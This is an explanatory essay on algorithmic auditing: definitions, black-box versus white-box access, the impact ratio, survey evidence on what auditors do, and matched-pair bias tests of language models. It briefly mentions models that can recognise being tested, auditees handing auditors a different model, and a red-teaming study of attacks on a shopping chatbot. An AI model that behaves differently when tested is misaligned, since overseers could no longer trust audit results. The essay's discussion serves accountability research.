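# Combining technical and qualitative methods in algorithmic auditing

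## What an algorithmic audit is and what methods it can use

In an algorithmic audit, people who did not build an AI system check it against stated expectations, so that someone is accountable for the result. The organisation whose system they examine is called the auditee. The system might rank job applicants, choose which videos a person sees next, or help a child welfare agency decide which families to investigate. Some auditors feed the system test cases and count the results. Others read source code or company documents, or talk to the people the system affects. Audits have long been routine in finance and food safety, but their use on AI is recent, and auditors still disagree about which activities count as audits.

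The definition above follows *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. Under this definition, auditors may work for the same company as the engineers, but only as a separate team or under a process distinct from the engineering. They must name a target, which excludes studies of hypothetical models that researchers trained for the purpose. Testing a stand-in can be acceptable, as when auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software underlying it. Auditors must also aim for accountability, so a paper that measures fairness in the abstract does not count.

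Other writers define an audit more narrowly. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public systems and excluded nine papers on how people experience an algorithm, including an interview study about software that scores neighbourhoods for walkability. The review also excluded five histories of how a system came to be, because they did not include a substantial audit of the algorithm itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for work on the technology alone and "assurance" for work that also reviews the organisation's processes. Narrow definitions like these settle by wording whether interviews and documents help to hold anyone to account, a question that should depend on evidence.

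### Benchmarks and impact assessments

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which anyone can score a model and compare it with others. It is not tied to a particular deployment, and nobody is accountable for a low score. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes one kind of audit, the functional audit, as an extension of benchmarking that tests whether a system still performs as intended once it is in use.

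In practice, it is easy to confuse auditing a model with auditing a system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, cites researchers who claimed to audit melanoma-classification systems but measured only the model's properties, such as its sensitivity (the share of melanomas it catches). A system also includes the settings and the people around the model, and these can change the result. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80%, which police would probably use too. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021)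 conclude from this dispute that audits are most meaningful when they test a system under actual rather than ideal conditions of use.

An impact assessment estimates the effects a system may have, and the organisation responsible for the system usually conducts it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes it from an audit because such assessments are typically internal, and because an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. That requirement suits an assurance engagement, a professional review modelled on financial auditing that ends in a formal opinion on whether stated criteria are met. It suits a university team's exposé less well, since researchers can embarrass a company into changing its product without issuing a verdict, so independence from the system's builders is a better test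 of whether a study is an audit.

### Who audits, and what they can see

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sorts auditors by their relationship to the organisation that developed the system. A first-party auditor works inside it. A second-party auditor works for it under contract, as consulting firms do. A third-party auditor has no contract with it and is typically an academic, a journalist or a campaigning group. The terms "internal" and "independent" do not match these categories exactly. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contractual relationship as an internal auditor, including both employees and hired firms. They also count the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act as internal, because the audited organisation often selects and pays them.

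The tie matters because it largely decides what an auditor gets to look at. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the usual vocabulary:

- Black-box access is the ability to put inputs into a system and see its outputs, and nothing more.
- White-box access opens the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor retrain it.
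- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the organisation developed and deployed the system, such as documentation, training data, source code and internal evaluations.

Under this scheme, an auditor who has the complete model may still know nothing about the data behind it. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues think it is not enough for a rigorous audit.

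First-party auditors can normally access internal documents and data, but outsiders have reason to doubt their independence. Second-party auditors may get similar access, and outsiders have some of the same reasons to doubt them. Third-party auditors may be limited to methods that use publicly available data, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). They can choose their own targets, but Birhane and colleagues note that this freedom comes with no legal protection and a risk that the company will retaliate after they publish.

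### The four stages of an audit

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and recruiters call the people near the top. Birhane and colleagues divide an audit of such a system into four stages, though not every audit includes all of them.

Auditors begin with harms discovery, in which they decide which system to examine, whom it may harm and how. In an audit of hiring software, they may start from rejected applicants' complaints or look for problems themselves. These decisions limit the rest of the audit. A team that sets out to measure sex discrimination, for example, will probably not notice that the software garbles scanned CVs.

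Next, auditors identify the standard they will hold the system to. It can be as loose as a published set of AI principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. A loose standard is hard to fail. Auditors can easily check whether a system meets an exact one, but a system that meets it can still do the harm that prompted the audit.

In the third step, performance analysis, the auditors evaluate the software with whatever data and access they have. They might compare its past recommendations for women and men, then ask recruiters how far down the list they read.

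The last stage is communication. The audience may be the auditee, a regulator or the public, and for a first-party audit it may be the company's own legal and engineering teams. Timing affects what the audience can do with the findings. An employer can decline to use hiring software before launch, but after a year of use it also has to consider the applicants who were rejected.

### Technical methods

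Published taxonomies of audits tend to mix up methods with standards. *Impact Matters!* (2026) lists five types: governance or compliance, ethics-based, empirical, technical, and data audits. "Ethics-based" describes the standard the auditor applies, while "empirical" describes how the auditor gathers evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sorts audits into ethical, legal, and technical ones and adds that a single audit can be all three. Sorting by method alone leaves two groups, technical review and qualitative assessment.

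Technical review means measuring or inspecting a system's data, code, model or behaviour. Input review is the part that examines what goes into the system. An auditor of the hiring software might list the variables it uses and find the applicant's postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity in a segregated city. Researchers have also audited whole training datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet.

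Output testing examines the results a system produces. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, gives the example of a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that systems classifying photographs of people by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Bandy, borrowing definitions from Sandvig and colleagues, distinguishes several ways to collect outputs. In a direct scrape, researchers query the system systematically, for instance through its programming interface. In a sock puppet audit, they write programs that impersonate users. In a crowdsourced audit, they pay real users to do the testing. Researchers can also use volunteers. The news organisation The Markup, for example, recruited a panel of people who installed a custom browser that recorded data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Such a panel captures what real people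 see, but unlike sock puppets, it does not let researchers vary one user characteristic at a time.

Code inspection means reading the program itself. In the hiring software, an auditor might find a line that discards every applicant with a gap of more than six months between jobs. Inferring that rule from outside could take thousands of queries. Bandy considered code inspection underexplored, even though companies had released the code of a growing number of influential algorithms.

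### The impact ratio

Output tests of hiring systems often produce a single figure, the impact ratio. This is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the rates are 0.30 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign. The threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's section of the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. However, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is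 based on small numbers.

The exceptions exist because the evidence of a real difference can be much stronger in a case that passes the threshold than in one that fails it. If software selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.75, which fails. By a standard test of two proportions, a gap at least this wide would occur about 14% of the time even if the software treated both groups alike. If it selects 340 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio rises to 0.85, which passes, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

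The 0.80 threshold is a benchmark, not a legal finding. A claimant in a US case of this type must show that a specific employment practice caused the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can then point to an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Federal support for the threshold is also weakening. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, declared the guidelines unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind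 them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautioned employers that the opinion did not make it safe to stop monitoring. An auditor can still compute a ratio of 0.75, but its implications for the employer are now harder to determine, and further testing of the software will not settle them.

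### Qualitative methods

That question belongs to legal analysis, which is one kind of qualitative assessment. The family also takes in documents, interviews, observation and consultation.

Documents and organisational records can reveal arrangements that cannot be detected from a system's outputs. When Mökander and Floridi audited AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, they found that external partners had supplied training data and models. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* describes their assessment of how far this dependence limited what the company or its auditors could examine. Interviews can show how people use a system. For example, a recruiter might say they never scroll past the first page of a ranking, which makes the number of candidates on that page the effective cut-off.

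Observation can reveal what people would not think to mention. The sociologist Lauren Rivera's ethnography of hiring at elite firms, which studied people rather than software, identified nine stages from recruitment to final deliberation and found that privileged applicants had an advantage throughout. Consultation lets affected people take part in the assessment. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of child welfare algorithms by Brown and colleagues, who held workshops with front-line workers and with families affected by the algorithms.

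No widely used standard specifies which of these methods an audit must include. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan, catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that do algorithmic audits or directly relevant work. It describes such audits as poorly defined and says this makes it difficult to verify claims that someone has audited a system.

### Two ancestors

Social scientists ran "audit studies" long before the term was applied to software. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers documented racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited, and residents often collected the data themselves. Large housing audits in the 1970s sent real people to look for homes. Researchers later came to prefer fictitious applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements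 with four résumés each and varied the names. Mökander reports that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, an impact ratio of about 0.67. Vecchione and colleagues report that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to get a callback, which would be a wider gap. The sock puppet method used in algorithmic audits is based directly on the fictitious applicant. Auditors in this tradition tend to be adversaries of the organisations they study, and they want results that will provoke a reaction. Their work also shares a weakness with the earlier studies, which Vecchione and colleagues call the "thin slice". In one analysis of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Residents had mostly stopped helping to run the studies as the demand for statistical rigour grew.

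The other ancestor of algorithmic auditing is the professional audit of accounts and workplaces. Mökander dates its modern form to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. From the 1980s, accountants began to assess how an organisation manages risk as well as its past transactions. Safety auditing goes back to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Safety auditors use checklists and interviews because most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than broken parts. These professional auditors need access to the auditee's files, and they usually hope to improve its procedures. Mökander, borrowing a term from the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes their main product as comfort. Their access gives them evidence that no outsider could get, but it also makes them dependent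 on the auditee's cooperation, and their work can become box-ticking. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that conflicts of interest can compromise AI audits, as they have compromised audits of companies' environmental and social records. An accountant and a discrimination researcher can therefore audit the same hiring software with little overlap in their work, since the accountant reads the vendor's risk register while the researcher submits applications from invented people without telling anyone.

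## What auditors and non-auditors say an audit should include

In autumn 2021, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed auditors and non-auditors about what a good algorithmic audit needs, as part of *Who Audits the Auditors?*, their field scan of the people and organisations involved in auditing. The survey is the most direct evidence on whether auditors want the same methods as people who study, regulate or campaign about audits.

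The researchers began with ten interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with the heads of three auditing firms, the AI ethics lead at Deloitte UK, two executives of the hiring-software company pymetrics, a researcher, a journalist, and three people who run audits inside technology companies. They then ran a questionnaire from 23 September to 29 October. At first they sent it only to people in their catalogue. Later they posted the link on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group founded by Buolamwini that campaigns against harmful AI. Of the 152 people who answered, 57 came from the invited list and 95 from the public outreach.

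Only 56 of the 152 respondents had worked on an audit. Of these, 12 identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. Respondents could pick more than one role, so at least 17 of the 56 picked none of the three. The full sample also included 65 advocates but only three regulators. Ninety respondents lived in the United States, and only one auditor came from each of Africa, Asia and South America. The answers therefore mostly reflect American opinion from a year before ChatGPT, when audits usually examined systems such as hiring or credit software.

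### Agreement on the ingredients

When the survey asked which features a good audit must have, large majorities chose each of the four main options: external qualitative risk assessment (77%), internal qualitative risk assessment (79%), technical review of inputs (78%) and technical review of outputs (80%). The highest and lowest figures differ by about five people, which is too small a difference to rank the options.

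Costanza-Chock and colleagues call this a consensus that audits need both technical and qualitative analysis. The four separate percentages do not quite establish that, because they do not show how many people chose both kinds, but they do set a minimum. If 21% of respondents left out internal qualitative assessment and 20% left out the review of outputs, at least 59% must have chosen both. The minimum for all four features together is only 14%, although the real figure is probably much higher.

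Respondents could also call a feature necessary without giving up another, whereas a client with a fixed budget has to choose between paying for another month of interviews and another month of testing.

The two preferences can coexist, as they did for one interviewee, R1, who leads internal audits at a social media company. R1 said that any good audit needs a "measurable, code-based aspect", but also that an audit has to be interdisciplinary to work, with legal staff, product staff and model developers all taking part.

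### How large is the difference?

The paper reports that auditors put slightly more emphasis on technical assessment and non-auditors slightly more on qualitative assessment, but its text gives no percentages for either group and no statistical test. With 56 auditors and 96 non-auditors, and nearly four in five people choosing each feature, the groups would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A difference the paper calls slight was probably smaller than that. It may be real, but it is weak evidence that auditors and non-auditors are sharply divided over what an audit should include.

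Respondents seem to have split much more sharply over the statement that bias audits should focus on disparate outcomes, meaning unequal results for different groups, and that a system's code and methodology are not important for deciding whether bias is present. Among all respondents, 74% disagreed, compared with only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors. The paper does not report a figure for second-party auditors.

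Those two low percentages describe very few people. If all 12 first-party auditors answered, 33% means four of them, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with that result) runs from 14% to 61%. The third-party figure of 38% can't come from all 11 auditors in that group, because four would be 36% and five would be 45%. Three out of eight would round to 38%, so perhaps three third-party auditors skipped the question, in which case the interval runs from about 14% to 69%. Both intervals stop short of 74%, which suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the low percentages, but they also allow for a majority of either group rejecting the statement. If the researchers singled out these two groups because their answers stood out, chance is a more likely explanation than the intervals imply.

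The wording is a bigger problem than the numbers. The statement joins two claims, so an auditor who thinks outcomes should come first but also wants to read the code can't answer accurately. The second claim is also narrower than it looks, because it concerns only whether bias is present. If a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.60 for women across thousands of applicants, an auditor can reasonably conclude from that figure alone that there is a disparity, and still need the code to find the cause. That auditor might agree with the statement and still examine the training data at length.

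The question also does not separate people who favour technical methods from those who favour qualitative ones, because testing outcomes and reading code are both technical work. Someone who wants only outcome statistics and someone who wants the code inspected disagree mainly about which technical work to do. The 33% and 38% are therefore not the missing figures for the slight lean towards technical assessment.

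Some of the auditors interviewed emphasized qualitative work. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, called the signals in the data almost the least interesting product of an audit, because the harms come from social conditions that auditors cannot understand without interviewing users. Reid Blackman of the consultancy Virtue pointed out that a system cannot satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so someone has to choose among them for each case. Blackman described that choice as ethical and qualitative.

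### What auditors report doing

The survey also asked auditors what they assess, and 46 of them answered.

| What auditors assess | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness | 78% |
| Quality of training data | 78% |
| Real-world outcomes | 74% |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | 65% |
| Security, privacy and consent | 59% |
| Corporate environment and engineering process | 52% |
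| Systems for reporting harm or appealing decisions | 52% |

The paper's running text gives 77% and 51% instead of 78% and 52%. The text's figures would fit 43 respondents but not 46, though the difference is unimportant.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues conclude that auditors favour quantitative methods over qualitative ones, and the table broadly supports them. Only 46% of auditors check whether an appeals process is adequate, and 24% look at protection for whistleblowers. More than 70% use each of four methods: checking whether the training data suits the purpose, checking whether it represents the population, checking whether it is biased, and measuring accuracy for separate subgroups. The first three concern what goes into the system, which a reader would not expect from the outcomes question. Auditors as a group therefore spend much of their effort on inputs, whatever first-party and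 third-party auditors meant by their answers about code and methodology.

The least common practices also include both qualitative and technical work. Fewer than 40% of auditors examine the diversity of the development team, train the auditee's staff to recognise harm, or do the technical work of testing how a system holds up against deliberate misuse. Two-thirds of auditors check legal compliance, which they can hardly do with statistics alone.

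Auditors' beliefs and practices differ most clearly on involving the people a system affects. Of the 46 auditors, 19 (41%) said that involving those most at risk of harm was critical, but only two provided documentation of such involvement. The second figure may understate how often it happens, because auditors shared little documentation of any kind. Of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results, and several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Thirty-five per cent of auditors either did not know about reporting of actual harm or did not include it in their audits, and another 30% considered harm reports but did not treat them as critical.

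Even the auditors' statistical work was narrower than they described. Almost three-quarters said they tested fairness for groups beyond those the law protects, but when the survey listed specific groups, age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only ones that more than half of the auditors selected. About 65% said they looked at combinations of groups, such as Black women, but too few shared examples for the researchers to check this claim.

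Respondents did not follow a common procedure. Only 7% said they used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% used none of the ready-made fairness tools named in the survey. Auditors who said they assess fairness may therefore have done quite different things.

### What stands in their way

Auditors ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit above all other barriers. Several interviewees attributed the reluctance to lawyers. O'Sullivan said legal teams tend to think a company is safer if it does not know how much its models discriminate. R1 had heard companies decline to investigate their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

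The survey then asked about unmet needs, and 43 auditors replied. The most common unmet need was a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, which 65% lacked. About half lacked the power to require changes before a system's launch (53%) or changes to engineering practice (51%). Some could not get the evidence they wanted, including reports of harm (42%), the system's outputs or decisions (40%), and its technical inputs (35%). While 35% could not reach people who had dealt with the system in real life, only 23% lacked access to the people who had built or deployed it. Thirty-seven per cent could not publish a report, and 37% could not produce an internal one. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

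No first-party auditor reported a lack of access to data or technical material, but 58% of second-party auditors and half of third-party auditors did. The journalist interviewed, a third-party auditor who scrapes websites for data, named the law as the biggest barrier. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had long been read as making it a crime to break a website's terms of service, which large-scale scraping often does. The journalist still worried about the act, even though a federal court had ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate it.

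The whole sample agreed more on policy than on methods. Ninety-five per cent thought the law should require audits, 53% only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all systems. Eighty-two per cent wanted mandatory disclosure of results, split almost evenly between full results and key metrics. Respondents were divided 47% to 53% on whether regulation should define an audit explicitly or only offer standards. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, while O'Sullivan feared that without one, disingenuous firms would rush to sell something called an audit.

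Formal accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of 13 regulatory proposals, and 75 respondents put it last. British policy has since moved towards accreditation. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a consortium will write a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance practitioners in its first year. techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry group. The consortium will also map the information that practitioners need from clients. Professional certification may follow, probably starting with AI auditors.

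### Later evidence on practice

None of the later studies discussed here used the same questions for auditors and non-auditors, so they cannot confirm or refute the slight difference between the groups. They do provide much information about what auditors do in practice.

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 private-sector auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022, months after the field scan's survey. Five of the organisations had first-party auditors, and most of the others worked for clients under contract. Ten organisations did what the researchers call governance audits, which look at how a company develops and manages its AI. Five did algorithmic audits of the data, performance and outcomes of particular systems, four did both, and four sold auditing software. Governance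 work was therefore more common than algorithmic work in this sample, and auditing was not limited to statistical tests.

Even so, these auditors concentrated on a few technical subjects: bias, privacy and explainability (whether anyone can say why a system produced a given result). They mainly identified risks, often with questionnaires and scorecards, and validated models. Validation sometimes covered the development process but more often covered only the model's outputs. The auditors dealt mostly with data scientists, engineers, executives and compliance staff, and seldom with the public or vulnerable groups.

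Together with the field scan, this suggests that "qualitative" is too broad a label for what audits lack. The people auditors talk to usually work for the company. In the 2021 survey, fewer auditors said they lacked evidence from staff than from any other source. An audit of hiring software could include 20 interviews with the vendor's engineers and managers but nothing from a rejected applicant.

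For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 resources that auditors use or could use, and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. About 190 of the resources help auditors to set or manage standards, about 120 help them to analyse performance, and two are for qualitative analysis. The paper's text and its summary table differ by ten on each of the first two counts.

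That last number is easy to overread, because a count of audit tools will underestimate qualitative work. Interviewers need little specialised equipment and can use general software. Schiff and colleagues, for example, analysed their own transcripts in ATLAS.ti, a program for labelling passages of text on any subject. Many of the tools for standards are also documents rather than software, including 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments. The count is better evidence of where tool-builders have put their effort, and little of it has gone into involving affected people. Only six resources help auditors set standards together with the groups concerned. The interviewees noticed gaps of this kind. One, from a civil society group, wanted guidance on "the non-fairness components of an audit", and others recognised that they needed to work with affected communities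 but did not necessarily have the means.

Ojewale and colleagues also cite the field scan and describe its 152 respondents as audit practitioners, but almost two-thirds of the respondents had never worked on an audit. Readers who see the survey's figures second-hand may therefore mistake the opinions of the whole sample for those of auditors.

Academic researchers have also shaped the options by choosing what to develop measures for. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers, most published between 2017 and 2023, and records which part of an AI system each measure examines. Of these measures, 57.3% examine the model itself, 42.6% its outputs, 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs, and 16.2% data or other inputs. The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures examine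 more than one part.

The researchers' collection of measures shows an imbalance within technical review. Checks on training data were among the most common activities in the 2021 survey, yet fewer than one in six measures target inputs. Auditors who examine data may have to rely more on their own judgement, or on custom methods, than those who examine a model. The collection cannot show that the field neglects qualitative assessment, because the researchers searched computing publications for measures and were very unlikely to find an interview or a legal analysis there.

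Most of these measures also lack an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Only 26.9% came with one, and few of those papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. An auditor can therefore compute a fairness score correctly and still need a lawyer, a product manager or an affected user to say whether it matters.

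Descriptions of auditing based on the literature also call for caution, because researchers may recommend methods that working auditors have never tried. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of audits that look at how the parts of AI systems work together, 65.5% of the 58 documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

Auditors of generative AI commonly look for prompts that make a system misbehave. In the newest study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested a shopping chatbot this way, with and without AI assistants. With assistance, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but people often accepted the assistants' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. The researchers also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such findings. They wanted to know how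 much of the system's behaviour the audit had covered, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. Four people are too few to represent a profession, but their requests suggest that auditees value technical evidence partly because engineers can rerun the test.

### Why auditors might lean towards technical methods

The difference in the 2021 survey may come partly from who answered it. Most respondents were recruited through public outreach, including a campaigning organisation's mailing list, and 65 of the 152 called themselves advocates. These respondents plausibly care more than average about the experience of people harmed by AI systems. When recruiting auditors, the researchers focused on professionals and did not systematically seek out people who run community-based or participatory audits. Both choices would bias the results toward the difference the survey found.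 This is conjecture, since the paper does not compare invited respondents with the rest, but the difference is small enough that a small bias could produce it.

Training is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is also indirect. Birhane and colleagues observe that civil society auditors tend to be good at communication and advocacy but sometimes lack the technical capacity for complex quantitative analysis. If people recommend the methods they know, professional auditors with a background in data science would recommend measurement. The survey's published results can't be used to test this idea because they don't break down answers by training.

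Limited access to technical material cannot fully explain why some auditors accept an audit of outcomes alone. Third-party auditors may accept one because they often cannot see anything else, but first-party auditors were at least as willing to do so, and they reported no trouble getting technical material.

There is better evidence that clients and the law influence what audits include. Auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues negotiated the scope of their work with clients, and regulation often determined what model validation the clients asked for. In the field scan, Alex Vaughan, the chief science officer of pymetrics, was asked about transgender and intersex people. Vaughan replied that the law did not require clients to check for disparate impact on very small groups, and added that small samples were a real difficulty. An auditor in that position may test for disparate impact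 by race and sex because the client pays for those tests, whatever the auditor would prefer.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools has since made the same pressure explicit, and it shows how a legal requirement can reduce an audit to one output test. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law requires an independent auditor to assess a tool's disparate impact by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity, but examining other features is optional. *Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law and concludes that it failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law cannot explain the survey answers, because the city council passed it in November 2021, just after the survey closed.

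Auditors who do this statutory work may not think it is enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by practitioners who carry out both bias tests and ethical risk assessments, sets out criteria for auditing compliance with the New York law. They argue that purely mathematical views of bias are not enough to capture its effects or prevent discrimination. Counting the tests in their reports would therefore misrepresent what they believe an audit should include.

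Commercial interest might add to the effect. A UK government study, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. It divided their products into two main groups, one for technical tools and the other for advice, training and procedures. Companies have an obvious reason to recommend what they sell, such as testing software or consulting. Whether this incentive affects auditors' sincere opinions is a guess, and it would not apply to academics or journalists.

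Some third-party auditors prefer to study outputs because they distrust inside access, not because they lack skills or access. A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues described inside access as potentially "a trap", because the company controls what outsiders can see. The journalist usually knew nothing about the algorithm itself and was content to analyse its outputs, because "the outputs are the real-life impact".

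## The case for testing what a system does

Auditors who favour output testing start with the people a system affects. An applicant whom hiring software ranks last loses the interview, whatever the vendor intended, so these auditors examine the ranking. Testing also gives them evidence about the actual system, so they do not have to take the company's word for how it works. They can use the same test on a simple formula or a neural network, often without anyone's permission, and other people can repeat it.

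Whether an audit method needs a company's permission matters more as companies disclose less. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, competition has made AI companies more restrictive about their data and designs, which makes black-box methods more attractive. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of audits of online platforms already use these methods, inferring an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs.

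### Why black-box access is the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue for testing what a system does. They compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and how its components connect, without the learned weights), and the finished model.

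The first three share a weakness because many different models can come from the same data, procedure or skeleton. A vendor could train two hiring models on the same CVs with different settings, and one might rank women much lower than the other. An auditor who had seen only the CVs could not tell which model the vendor was selling. Evidence from the finished model avoids this problem. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to that model, so Cen and Alur call it the minimum for an informative audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part.

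Proponents of testing what a system does still see some value in examining how it was built. Around 2017, Facebook's feed algorithm gave an emotional "reaction" to a post five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the training procedure could have questioned that weight early, but could not have determined from the weight alone how much more misinformation users would see.

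Cen and Alur list several advantages of black-box tests. The tests expose few trade secrets, and auditors can run them before launch on situations that have not yet happened. Auditors can also reuse them after the developer rebuilds the model, as long as inputs and outputs keep the same form. Software is also easier to test than people. To test human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather them all and give them applications to assess, and the recruiters could hide their preferences. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box test are guaranteed to match how the AI system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because a company could give auditors a different version from the one it sells, and some models can recognise a test. The paper later lists manipulation as an unsolved concern.

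Cen and Alur also concede that auditors cannot tell from a finished model what its developers intended or whether they worked carefully, and much of US law takes intent into account. A failed test does not show the company how to fix the problem, and it may not give an injured person the reasons they need to seek redress. For those purposes auditors need more than black-box access, though Cen and Alur think they seldom need full access.

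To decide how much more access auditors need, the paper treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first writes the requirement as a number, for example that selection rates for women and men may differ by at most five percentage points. The auditor then presumes either that the system complies or that it does not. If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditor must find strong evidence of a breach, and the company benefits from handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company must supply evidence that the system complies. Auditors can then ask whether a given form of access could provide enough evidence to overturn the presumption. For a gap in selection rates, queries and a realistic set of applicants may be enough. Under a presumption of compliance, however, a test that finds no significant gap does not prove that the system complies.

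Cen has since tested part of this argument. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups. They then trained other networks to estimate each gap, varying the networks' size, their access to the classifier's internals and the number of queries they had (from 4 to 100). Extra queries and larger networks helped more than access to the internals. In a second experiment, where a simulated developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input, access to the internals was decisive. The classifiers were tiny and their data artificial, so the results may not carry over to commercial products. Still, the results suggest that black-box tests are well suited to measuring gaps between groups if the auditee reports the outputs honestly.

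### Matched pairs

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers with fictitious résumés, and a matched-pair test applies the same method to software. The auditor submits many pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the name, and compares the results. Because everything else is the same, a consistent difference in the results must come from that detail. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one signalling a Black candidate and the other a White one.

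But a name used as a cue for race can also signal social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, so the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

The format of the test can matter as much as the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups after correction for the number of comparisons. But when the models ranked candidates, those listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic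 difference on that task. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could have mistaken this advantage for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats and planting a disparity of known size to check that the test can detect it.

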